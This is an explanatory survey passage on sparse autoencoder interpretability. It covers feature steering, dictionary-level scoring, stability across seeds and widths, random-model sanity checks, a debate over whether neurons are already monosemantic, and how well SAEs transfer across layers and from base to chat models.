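### Changing the feature and watching the output

Reading and scoring show what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses it as the label suggests. Researchers test this by changing the feature's value during a run. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero on a short Arabic passage. The model's predictions for the Arabic tokens got worse, while its prediction of a full stop improved. They also held features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched the features' interpretations.

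Templeton and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence for a feature they eventually labelled as errors in code. It fired on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Division by zero and invalid function arguments also triggered it, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a label.

They then changed the feature's value. On correct code, setting it to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message. On faulty code, setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output the correct code would produce. With an extra prompt symbol at the end, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this last effect depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

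These results are good evidence that the feature has the meaning in its label, but weaker evidence that it has no other meaning, because a feature with two meanings could pass a test designed around one of them. Setting the feature to several times its normal maximum also puts the model in states that ordinary text may never produce.

Two features with different triggers can also have nearly the same effect. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction where neither feature was active raised the model's score for the same chosen next word, by 0.56 on average for the first and 0.61 for the second.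 An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which feature had changed.

### Scores for whole dictionaries

Someone choosing between dictionaries needs a summary of thousands of features. The obvious one is an average of their explanation scores, but this gives a feature that hardly ever fires as much weight as one that contributes to many reconstructions. Zhang and Wang instead group features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activity in the code:

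$$\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right].$$

Their test also avoids the problem with rare features. A language model sees an explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's own activation range, and has to order them by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They also created a false explanation for each of 80 synthetic features by swapping high and middle activations. The ranking test scored the true explanation higher every time, while tests that only check whether a feature fires did so for at most 22 of the 80.

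Zhang and Wang applied the ranking test to more than 600 SAEs. The language model ordered 61.8% of the triples correctly for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This small difference appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs. It was larger for TopK dictionaries and not significant for Gated and JumpReLU ones, possibly because the versions tested had many features active at once.

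The most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average active feature. Two features count as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Dominance measures how active a feature is in the SAE's code. A very active feature doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation.

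Other scores do without explanations altogether. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose one that compares the inputs on which a feature fires. If $A_k$ is the set of inputs that activate feature $k$ and $B_i$ is the set of all features active on input $i$, the score is the average overlap between pairs of inputs:

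$$s_k = \mathbb{E}_{i,j \in A_k}\left[\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}\right].$$

Suppose a feature for bird wings fires on two images. The first also activates features for beaks, feathers and sky, and the second also activates features for beaks, feathers and branches. Counting the wing feature, the images share three of five features, so the overlap is 0.6. A feature that mixed wings with musical instruments would produce many pairs of images with little overlap.

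An older score uses a separate embedding model to compare the images, so the result depends on that model. Pairs of random images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in the image-and-text model CLIP and 0.07 in the vision model DINOv3, so CLIP makes almost any set of images look coherent. For dictionaries trained on DINOv3, the correlation between the old and new scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations.

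The new score measures whether a feature appears in one kind of context, which is not the same as having one meaning. A feature that responded only to red would score badly because it would fire on apples, fire engines and sunsets, whose other features have little in common. Filus and Pokuciński tested only vision and vision-language models, so it is unclear how well the score works on text, where a concept such as negation can occur in almost any context.

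### When a mixed feature is the better solution

So far, a feature with two meanings has looked like a defect of training. It can also be the best available solution, according to Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. "Rate" is their term for L0 and "distortion" for the squared reconstruction error. They measure polysemanticity on artificial data, where the true concept directions $v_\ell$ are known, by how far each of the $m$ feature directions $d_i$ is from its nearest concept:

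$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right).$$

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. A feature midway between two perpendicular concepts, like the absorbing feature for "short", contributes 0.5.

The simplest case has three concepts and room for two features. Suppose that 100 tokens include 12 with both legal text and a Latin phrase, 3 with legal text alone, 4 with Latin alone and 20 with a recipe. The concept directions are perpendicular and have length one, so each concept wrongly left out or added adds one to the squared error. The best dictionary with single meanings has features for Latin and recipes but none for legal text, so its total error is 15. A dictionary with one feature for "legal text and Latin" and another for recipes is wrong only on the 7 tokens where legal text or Latin appears alone, so its total error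 is 7. Neither dictionary uses more than one feature on any token.

A wider dictionary does not necessarily solve the problem. Three single-meaning features could reconstruct all the tokens, but two of them would have to fire on each of the 12 shared tokens. A TopK dictionary of these features with $k = 1$ would miss one concept on each shared token, for an error of 12. Replacing the legal-text feature with the mixed one would reduce the error to 3.

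In the two-feature case, mixing Latin with legal text is better than representing Latin alone whenever legal text accompanies Latin more than half the time. The concepts need not be correlated, since two unrelated concepts will often occur together if both are common. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that, at a fixed sparsity and error, reducing polysemanticity requires changing the training text. Their proofs about when mixing is better assume that concepts are perpendicular and that features are simple sums of them, but they don't claim that either holds for real activations. Still, the result fits the mismatch between explained variance and true concepts in *SynthSAEBench*.

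They also used the theory to check existing scores. Allowing more active features and more error should make a less polysemantic dictionary possible, so they reasoned that a good score should follow this trend. On TopK dictionaries for Gemma, the automated explanation score from *SAEBench* contradicted the trend in 89% of the pairs they compared, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence against automated scoring than it looks, because the theorem concerns the best possible dictionary under each limit, and a trained dictionary that is both less sparse and less accurate than another may simply be worse.

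These tests can therefore support, at most, the claim that a feature of a real model is "approximately monosemantic". Bricken and colleagues do not believe that their features are completely monosemantic, because the features may have other meanings at low activations. A claim is more precise if it includes the activation range, as with the Arabic-script feature, where 98% of the tokens that activate it above 5 are in that script. It also has to specify how broad the concept is. The code-error feature has one meaning if the concept is "errors in code", but several if division by zero and a misspelt variable count as different concepts.

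## Testing whether the features are the model's own units

A feature with one clear meaning may still be an accident of training. Another dictionary trained on the same activations could divide them differently and have equally clear labels, and researchers could not tell from the labels alone which division the model uses, if either. They look for such accidents by retraining from a different random start, changing the dictionary's width, and comparing trained dictionaries with partly random ones. Since October 2026, they have also argued over whether a model's neurons need untangling at all.

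### Training again from another seed

The random seed determines an SAE's starting weights. If the activations at a site had only one good decomposition, a new seed should change the order of the features but not the features themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed.

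The Hungarian algorithm matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one so that their average cosine similarity was as high as possible. It did this separately for the encoder directions and the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and the share was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

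Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better explanation scores on average, but many that recurred less also scored well. One of these detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87 out of 1, while the feature it was paired with responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that are easy to interpret, and a good explanation score does not mean that a feature will recur.

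How much SAEs trained with different seeds agree depends on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with wider dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the model's units. For example, absorption lowers the L1 penalty, so every seed could learn the same absorbed features.

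Some of the disagreement may come from too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The dictionaries used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data than the features needed, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features have stopped changing.

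Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge with more data under certain conditions. These include that training approaches the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. More data cannot make the second condition true if it is false.

Two dictionaries can also disagree about every feature and still agree about the space that those features cover. Suppose one run learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

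$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2), \quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions and span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none of the features would count as shared. According to Ghosh and colleagues, work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) suggests that something like this happens in practice, with the unstable features contributing little to reconstruction or prediction and clustering in small subspaces that do recur between seeds. In such cases, a claim about the subspace would be better supported than a claim about any one feature in it.

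### Comparing the effects of matched features

Two features can have similar directions and still do different things, because they may fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature from one layer, separately removed its partner from a dictionary with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

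$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pair passed when the partner came from a dictionary with random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. These controls show that the test is not too easy, but they are weak, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a learned direction will seldom have a close neighbour among a few thousand random ones.

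Li also gives a cheaper measure, which compares what the two features add at their own layer:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With the limit again set at 0.25, this measure wrongly predicted the result of the output test for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting.

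The formula also shows that a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. The error is at least $1 - c^2\rho^2$ for any value of $r$, so two features that always fire together in the same proportions, but whose directions have a cosine of 0.7, have an error of at least 0.51. Paulo and Belrose would count such a pair as shared if the encoder directions also matched, but by Li's rule, removing one should have a noticeably different effect from removing the other. Li tested only vision models, with dictionaries trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates may be quite different for language models.

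### Massive activations and the most important features

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in several models, contrary to what one might expect, the features that matter most to the model recur less reliably across runs than other features. It measures a feature's importance by how much the model's cross-entropy rises when the feature is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

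A small number of values in the residual stream are extremely large, often at the first token of a passage. These massive activations make the vectors in a middle layer vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component, which accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the models tested.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. Suppose it lies along the first axis and has a value of 12. One feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 12 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might instead learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each feature in one pair has a cosine of only 0.36 with each feature in the other, so the runs appear to have no features in common.

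Removing one feature from a pair leaves an error of 8 along an axis where the original activation was zero. This can damage the model's predictions even if the feature's label describes nothing the model uses. In GPT-2 and three other models, removing only the part of each important feature that lay outside the main component did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

TopK does not favor the single feature over the pair when both solutions fit within its limit on active features. An L1 penalty does, because it is $12\lambda$ for the single feature and $20\lambda$ for the pair. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Another remedy, removing the main component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction, raised the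 share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable. Even with the component handled separately, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred. Massive activations explain why the most important features seemed so unstable, but they don't explain most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found.

They also make explained variance misleading. If the main component has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

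$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the main component, so $w_1$ is worth measuring before training. Leaving out the first token reduced $w_1$ from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

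### Changing the width

Even if every seed gave the same features, researchers would still have to choose the number of features. That choice matters because feature splitting in a wider dictionary can change which properties get their own features. Splitting would be harmless if it only added detail to a narrower dictionary's general features.

Suppose a site represents each object by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions, where all six directions are perpendicular and have length one. A dictionary with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature, so that two are active for every object. A dictionary with nine features can instead give each combination, such as "red circle", its own feature, so that only one is active. Both reconstruct every object exactly. The L1 penalty per object is $2\lambda$ for the first and about $1.41\lambda$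 for the second, so training with nine features favours the combinations, whether or not later layers read colour and shape separately.

A canonical set of features would be unique and complete, and none of its features could be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs do not find such a set. According to Paulo and Belrose, part of the evidence comes from a "meta-SAE", a second autoencoder that breaks an SAE's features down into further features. In the example above, a meta-SAE trained on the nine combined directions could recover the six separate colours and shapes.

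A wide dictionary may cover more concepts but contain compound features. Choosing a narrower one does not solve the problem, because its features may be simpler but it will leave out rarer concepts. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both kept finding new features as they increased the width.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. Someone who wants to detect security flaws in code can still try SAEs of several widths and keep the feature that works best. But the absence of a deception feature in one SAE does not show that the model has no representation of deception.

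### Random models and frozen directions

Researchers also check whether the usual tests distinguish a good dictionary from one that could not have found the model's units. One way is to train an SAE on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Across many layers of Pythia-410M, SAEs for a random-weight version of the model had automated explanation scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained model.

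This is partly because a random network still preserves information about its input. Each token starts with its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires only on "nature" or only on a full stop. A language model can easily explain such a feature and predict when it will fire.

Defenders of SAEs reply that this is a weakness of the explanation scores, and that the features themselves are much worse in a random network. Bricken and colleagues had already tried the same control on their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and they could not find sensible interpretations for these. Defenders also mention features that track a token's position in a passage, which they would not expect in a random transformer. This is a good defense of particular features, but it means that a high average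 explanation score is weak evidence unless the researcher separates out the single-token features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They created 3,200 random concept directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 concepts active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same width and sparsity as the data. When all the concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

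This is a hard problem for an encoder that takes a single step. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.1, so interference from 20 active concepts adds up. Even an encoder that used the true directions would give dozens of absent concepts readings as strong as that of a typical present concept. TopK still found the right directions, but this doesn't show that it is the best choice for real models, where its features vary more between seeds than those of L1-trained SAEs.

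Its advantage also shrank on more realistic data. When some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some of the weights fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, the encoder directions did. A "soft-frozen" version allowed each decoder direction to move as long as its cosine with its starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests:

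| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute in the model without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Partly random SAEs can still learn a considerable amount. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn when each feature should fire, and the explanation score depends on this. A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The results therefore support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that good scores on these tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features,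 but they do not show that SAEs learn nothing.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in large models already have one main job. If he is right, there is less reason to train a dictionary on MLP neurons. Neurons are also part of the model, so unlike SAE features, they do not depend on an SAE's seed or width.

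His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Of the two explanations, only the V-shape predicts these responses. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V-shape in common.

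Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In passages that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he also describes a neuron that fired on "pr" and on apparently random Base64 strings. The decoded strings contained words with "pr".

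The essay's main numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The audit counts "neuron poles", apparently treating a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes that the technical companion paper has not yet been published.

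Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and earlier model. It also comes from a different test, which counted the neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variance in activation.

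Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and, according to the Hindustan Times, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The results being compared now come from the same model, but they still rely on different tests. With a sample this size, chance would usually shift the estimate by no more than four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

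Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. With a broad enough label, almost any group of inputs can seem to have something in common. Scoring the neurons' labels the same way as SAE features' labels, including on weak activations, would test his objection.

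Nanda also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does may be unable to rule out that it has another role in combination with other neurons. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata describes neurons as a form of control flow that lets some information through and keeps other information out. He calls monosemanticity, the property of having a single meaning, "almost the wrong question".

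Independent work supports paying more attention to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. This weakens the argument that researchers have to train a dictionary before they can trace a circuit, although explaining a behaviour with only a few neurons does not mean that each of them has one meaning.

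The case against superposition is weaker outside the MLP neurons. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of four families of language models. These models represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. The researchers found that the token vectors overlap, and that the overlap shrinks in proportion as the number of dimensions grows, as their theory of superposition predicts. This could be true even if each MLP neuron has one main function, because such neurons can still write overlapping directions into the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own to examine, and most of the large SAEs described so far were trained on it.

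## Applying a dictionary at a site it was not trained on

Researchers often want to use an existing dictionary somewhere new, such as at the next layer or in a fine-tuned version of the same model. The SAE's encoder returns a code for any vector of the right length, but the labels given to features at the original site may no longer be accurate at the new one.

### Sites with different dimensions or coordinates

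Sometimes a dictionary cannot be applied at another site because the activation vectors there have a different size. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder trained on the 512 MLP neurons cannot take the residual stream as input, because the residual stream has only 128 entries.

A dictionary can fail at another site even when the activation vectors there have the same length. Every MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but neuron 40 in one layer has no special connection with neuron 40 in the next. Renumbering a layer's neurons, and reordering the matrices around them to match, would not change the model's behavior. It would change the codes that a dictionary from another layer gives for the same computation, so those codes mean nothing. Similarly, the joined output of GPT-2 small's attention heads has 768 entries, the same length as the residual stream, so a dictionary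 trained on the stream would run on it without an error message but produce meaningless codes.

Separately trained models also use unrelated coordinates, even when they represent similar concepts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between the residual streams of different language models. They used these maps to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes, and found that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. Despite this similarity, a dictionary trained on one model does not work on another without such a map.

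The outputs of attention and MLP blocks share the residual stream's coordinates because the model adds them to it. But each output is only one block's contribution, and it usually has a much smaller magnitude and a different mean than the whole stream. An encoder trained on the stream would need at least new offsets and a new scale to work on these outputs.

### What changes along the residual stream

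A dictionary is more likely to transfer between two layers of the same residual stream, because the later layer keeps most of what the earlier one contained. But the vectors still change between layers in ways that can make the encoder's feature activations inaccurate.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of residual stream vectors increases across layers. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, normalise every vector before training one dictionary on a mixture of layers, because the scale varies so much.

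The JumpReLU feature described earlier has a threshold of 1, and its reading is 2 for its concept and 0.3 for overlap. At a later layer where the vectors are four times as long, the readings become 8 and 1.2, so the feature also fires on the overlap. At an earlier layer where the vectors are a quarter as long, the concept gives a reading of 0.5 and the feature does not fire. A TopK encoder without offsets would select the same features at any scale because it uses only the order of the readings, but it returns $k$ features no matter how badly they fit the vector.

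The average vector also differs between layers. If it shifts by $m$, the reading of a feature with encoder direction $w_i$ changes by $w_i \cdot m$ on every token. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, a shift of (0, 1) raises feature 2's reading by 0.87 and lowers feature 3's by the same amount. Feature 2 then fires on tokens that contain none of the three concepts, and feature 3 fails to fire on tokens where its concept is only weakly present.

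Differences between sites in the length and average of activation vectors are easy to correct. A researcher can subtract the new site's average, rescale the vectors to the length the encoder was trained on, and reverse both steps after decoding. For the same reason, Lawson and colleagues subtract each layer's average before comparing layers.

Changes in direction are harder to correct. Lawson and colleagues note that the stream's basis is not fixed from layer to layer. For this reason, the tuned lens, an earlier method for reading predictions from the stream, learns a separate transformation for each layer. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the squared difference is $2(1-c)$ times the squared length, so even at a similarity of 0.9 it is 20% of the squared length. Lawson and colleagues found that adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, but larger models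 usually have more layers, so small changes can still add up.

Blocks also add and erase concepts. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* cites work by Yun and colleagues (2021) in which shallow layers captured low-level features and deeper ones captured high-level patterns. A dictionary trained on a shallow layer has no feature for a concept that the model first represents in a deeper layer, so the SAE must leave that concept out of its reconstruction or describe it with features for something else. If a block has erased a concept, its feature should stop firing, unless another concept now lies along that feature's direction.

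Finally, an encoder learns which concepts overlap at its own site and how often they occur together. In the earlier absorption example, the feature for S-words detected along $s - h$, so it did not fire on "short". Suppose a later block erases $h$, the direction for that word, but leaves the first-letter direction $s$ unchanged. The S feature now fires on "short", even though neither feature's direction has moved and the reconstruction is still exact.

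### The three-feature example, rotated

The example with three concepts in two dimensions shows why a good reconstruction does not establish what the features mean. In that example, the SAE has features along three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart, and it encodes the input $2d_1 = (2, 0)$ as (2, 0, 0). Suppose another site represents the same three concepts at the same strengths, but with every direction rotated by 60 degrees.

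Concept 1 at strength 2 is now the vector (1, 1.73). Its inner products with the old directions are 1, 1 and −2, so the encoder returns the code (1, 1, 0), in which two concepts are active although only one is present. The decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which has the right direction but half the length. The squared error is 1, a quarter of the vector's squared length of 4.

A rotation of 120 degrees turns $2d_1$ into $2d_2$. The code becomes (0, 2, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect, but every label is wrong. Feature 2 fires for concept 1, feature 3 for concept 2, and feature 1 for concept 3.

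| Rotation | Code for concept 1 at strength 2 | Concepts reported | Share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0% |
| 30° | (1.73, 0, 0) | 1 | 25% |
| 60° | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 25% |
| 90° | (0, 1.73, 0) | 2 | 25% |
| 120° | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0% |

The loss stays at 25% from 30 to 90 degrees, even though the strongest feature changes from the right one to the wrong one within that range. From 90 to 120 degrees, the reconstruction improves, but the strongest feature is still the wrong one. Reconstruction quality alone therefore cannot show that the features kept their meanings at the new site.

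A real residual stream does not rotate as a whole like this, because each layer leaves most of its input unchanged. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a drifting direction is also unlikely to land exactly on another feature's direction. But a wide dictionary has many features that can partly substitute for one another, so a milder version of this problem is plausible. A new mixture of features could reconstruct a vector fairly well even though their labels no longer fit.

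### Every layer's dictionary on every other layer

In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between layers directly. They used Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 entries. At the end of each layer, they trained a JumpReLU SAE with 6,144 features, eight times the number of entries in the stream, on a billion tokens from the Pile. They then used each of the 12 SAEs to reconstruct the activations of all 12 layers without further training. In 132 of the 144 combinations, the SAE had not been trained on the layer it reconstructed.

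Measured by loss recovered, SAEs transferred partially to adjacent layers, and they reconstructed the layer before their own better than the layer after it. The SAEs trained on layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0), in the middle of the model, each scored nearly as well on the other layer's activations as that layer's own SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues nevertheless describe transfer in general as partial and possibly not reliable enough for downstream uses.

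They attribute the transfer between neighbours to the small angle between the activations of adjacent layers. That angle is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. One possible explanation is that the model represents more concepts in later layers, so a dictionary has some features with nothing to detect when applied to an earlier layer, but lacks necessary features when applied to a later one. Differences in the length of the activation vectors could also matter, since JumpReLU thresholds depend on scale. The experiment does not separate these causes.

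The same group reports in *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) that reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart, and that the loss of quality correlates with the angle between the layers' activations. Measuring this angle takes little compute, so it is a useful first check. They estimated it from 10 million tokens, 1% of what they used to train each SAE. Their experiments covered Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. The last layer of these models had a distinct pattern of reconstruction errors, so they concluded that it needs its own SAE.

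Because loss recovered has such a weak baseline, an SAE can score high in the layer-by-layer test and still do real damage. The test also did not check labels, and Ghilardi and colleagues compared the meanings of features only after training the borrowed SAEs further on the new layer. The scores for SAEs without that further training therefore don't show whether features kept their meanings or changed them, as in the 120-degree case.

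Pythia-160M is also very small. Adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, which is a reason to expect better transfer between them, but similar activation vectors do not necessarily have similar SAE codes. When Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all the layers of a model, many of its features were active at only a single layer for any given token.

### The same site in a fine-tuned model

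A chat model is usually a base model trained further on conversations. The layers and coordinates stay the same, so a dictionary trained on the base model is more likely to work at the same layer of the chat model than at a different layer of the base model.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested three pairs of models. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream at the same middle layer and both with text from the Pile. They then swapped the two SAEs. The results for the chat models, on held-out text from the Pile, were as follows:

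| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Increase in loss (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base model | 126 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 76% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 79% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base model | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

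On Mistral, the base model's SAE explained less of the variance than the chat model's own SAE but increased the loss only slightly more. On Qwen, the base model's SAE explained much less of the variance but increased the loss less than the chat model's SAE did, so which SAE is better there depends on the measure.

On Gemma, transfer failed completely. The negative explained variance means the reconstruction was far worse than using the average activation for every token. When the chat model's SAE was applied to the base model, an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 features were active per token, compared with 39 for the base model's own SAE. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the two Gemma models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found a severe loss of quality on Gemma-2b and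 much better transfer on Mistral-7B. Its comparison of individual features suggested that some Gemma features may transfer even though the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

The figures in the table exclude unusually long activation vectors, which make up less than 1% of the total and come mostly from special tokens and newlines. With them included, the base SAE's explained variance fell to 32% on Mistral's chat model and to −160% on Qwen's. Fine-tuning the Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model brought its explained variance back up to 65%. The original training used 800 million tokens.

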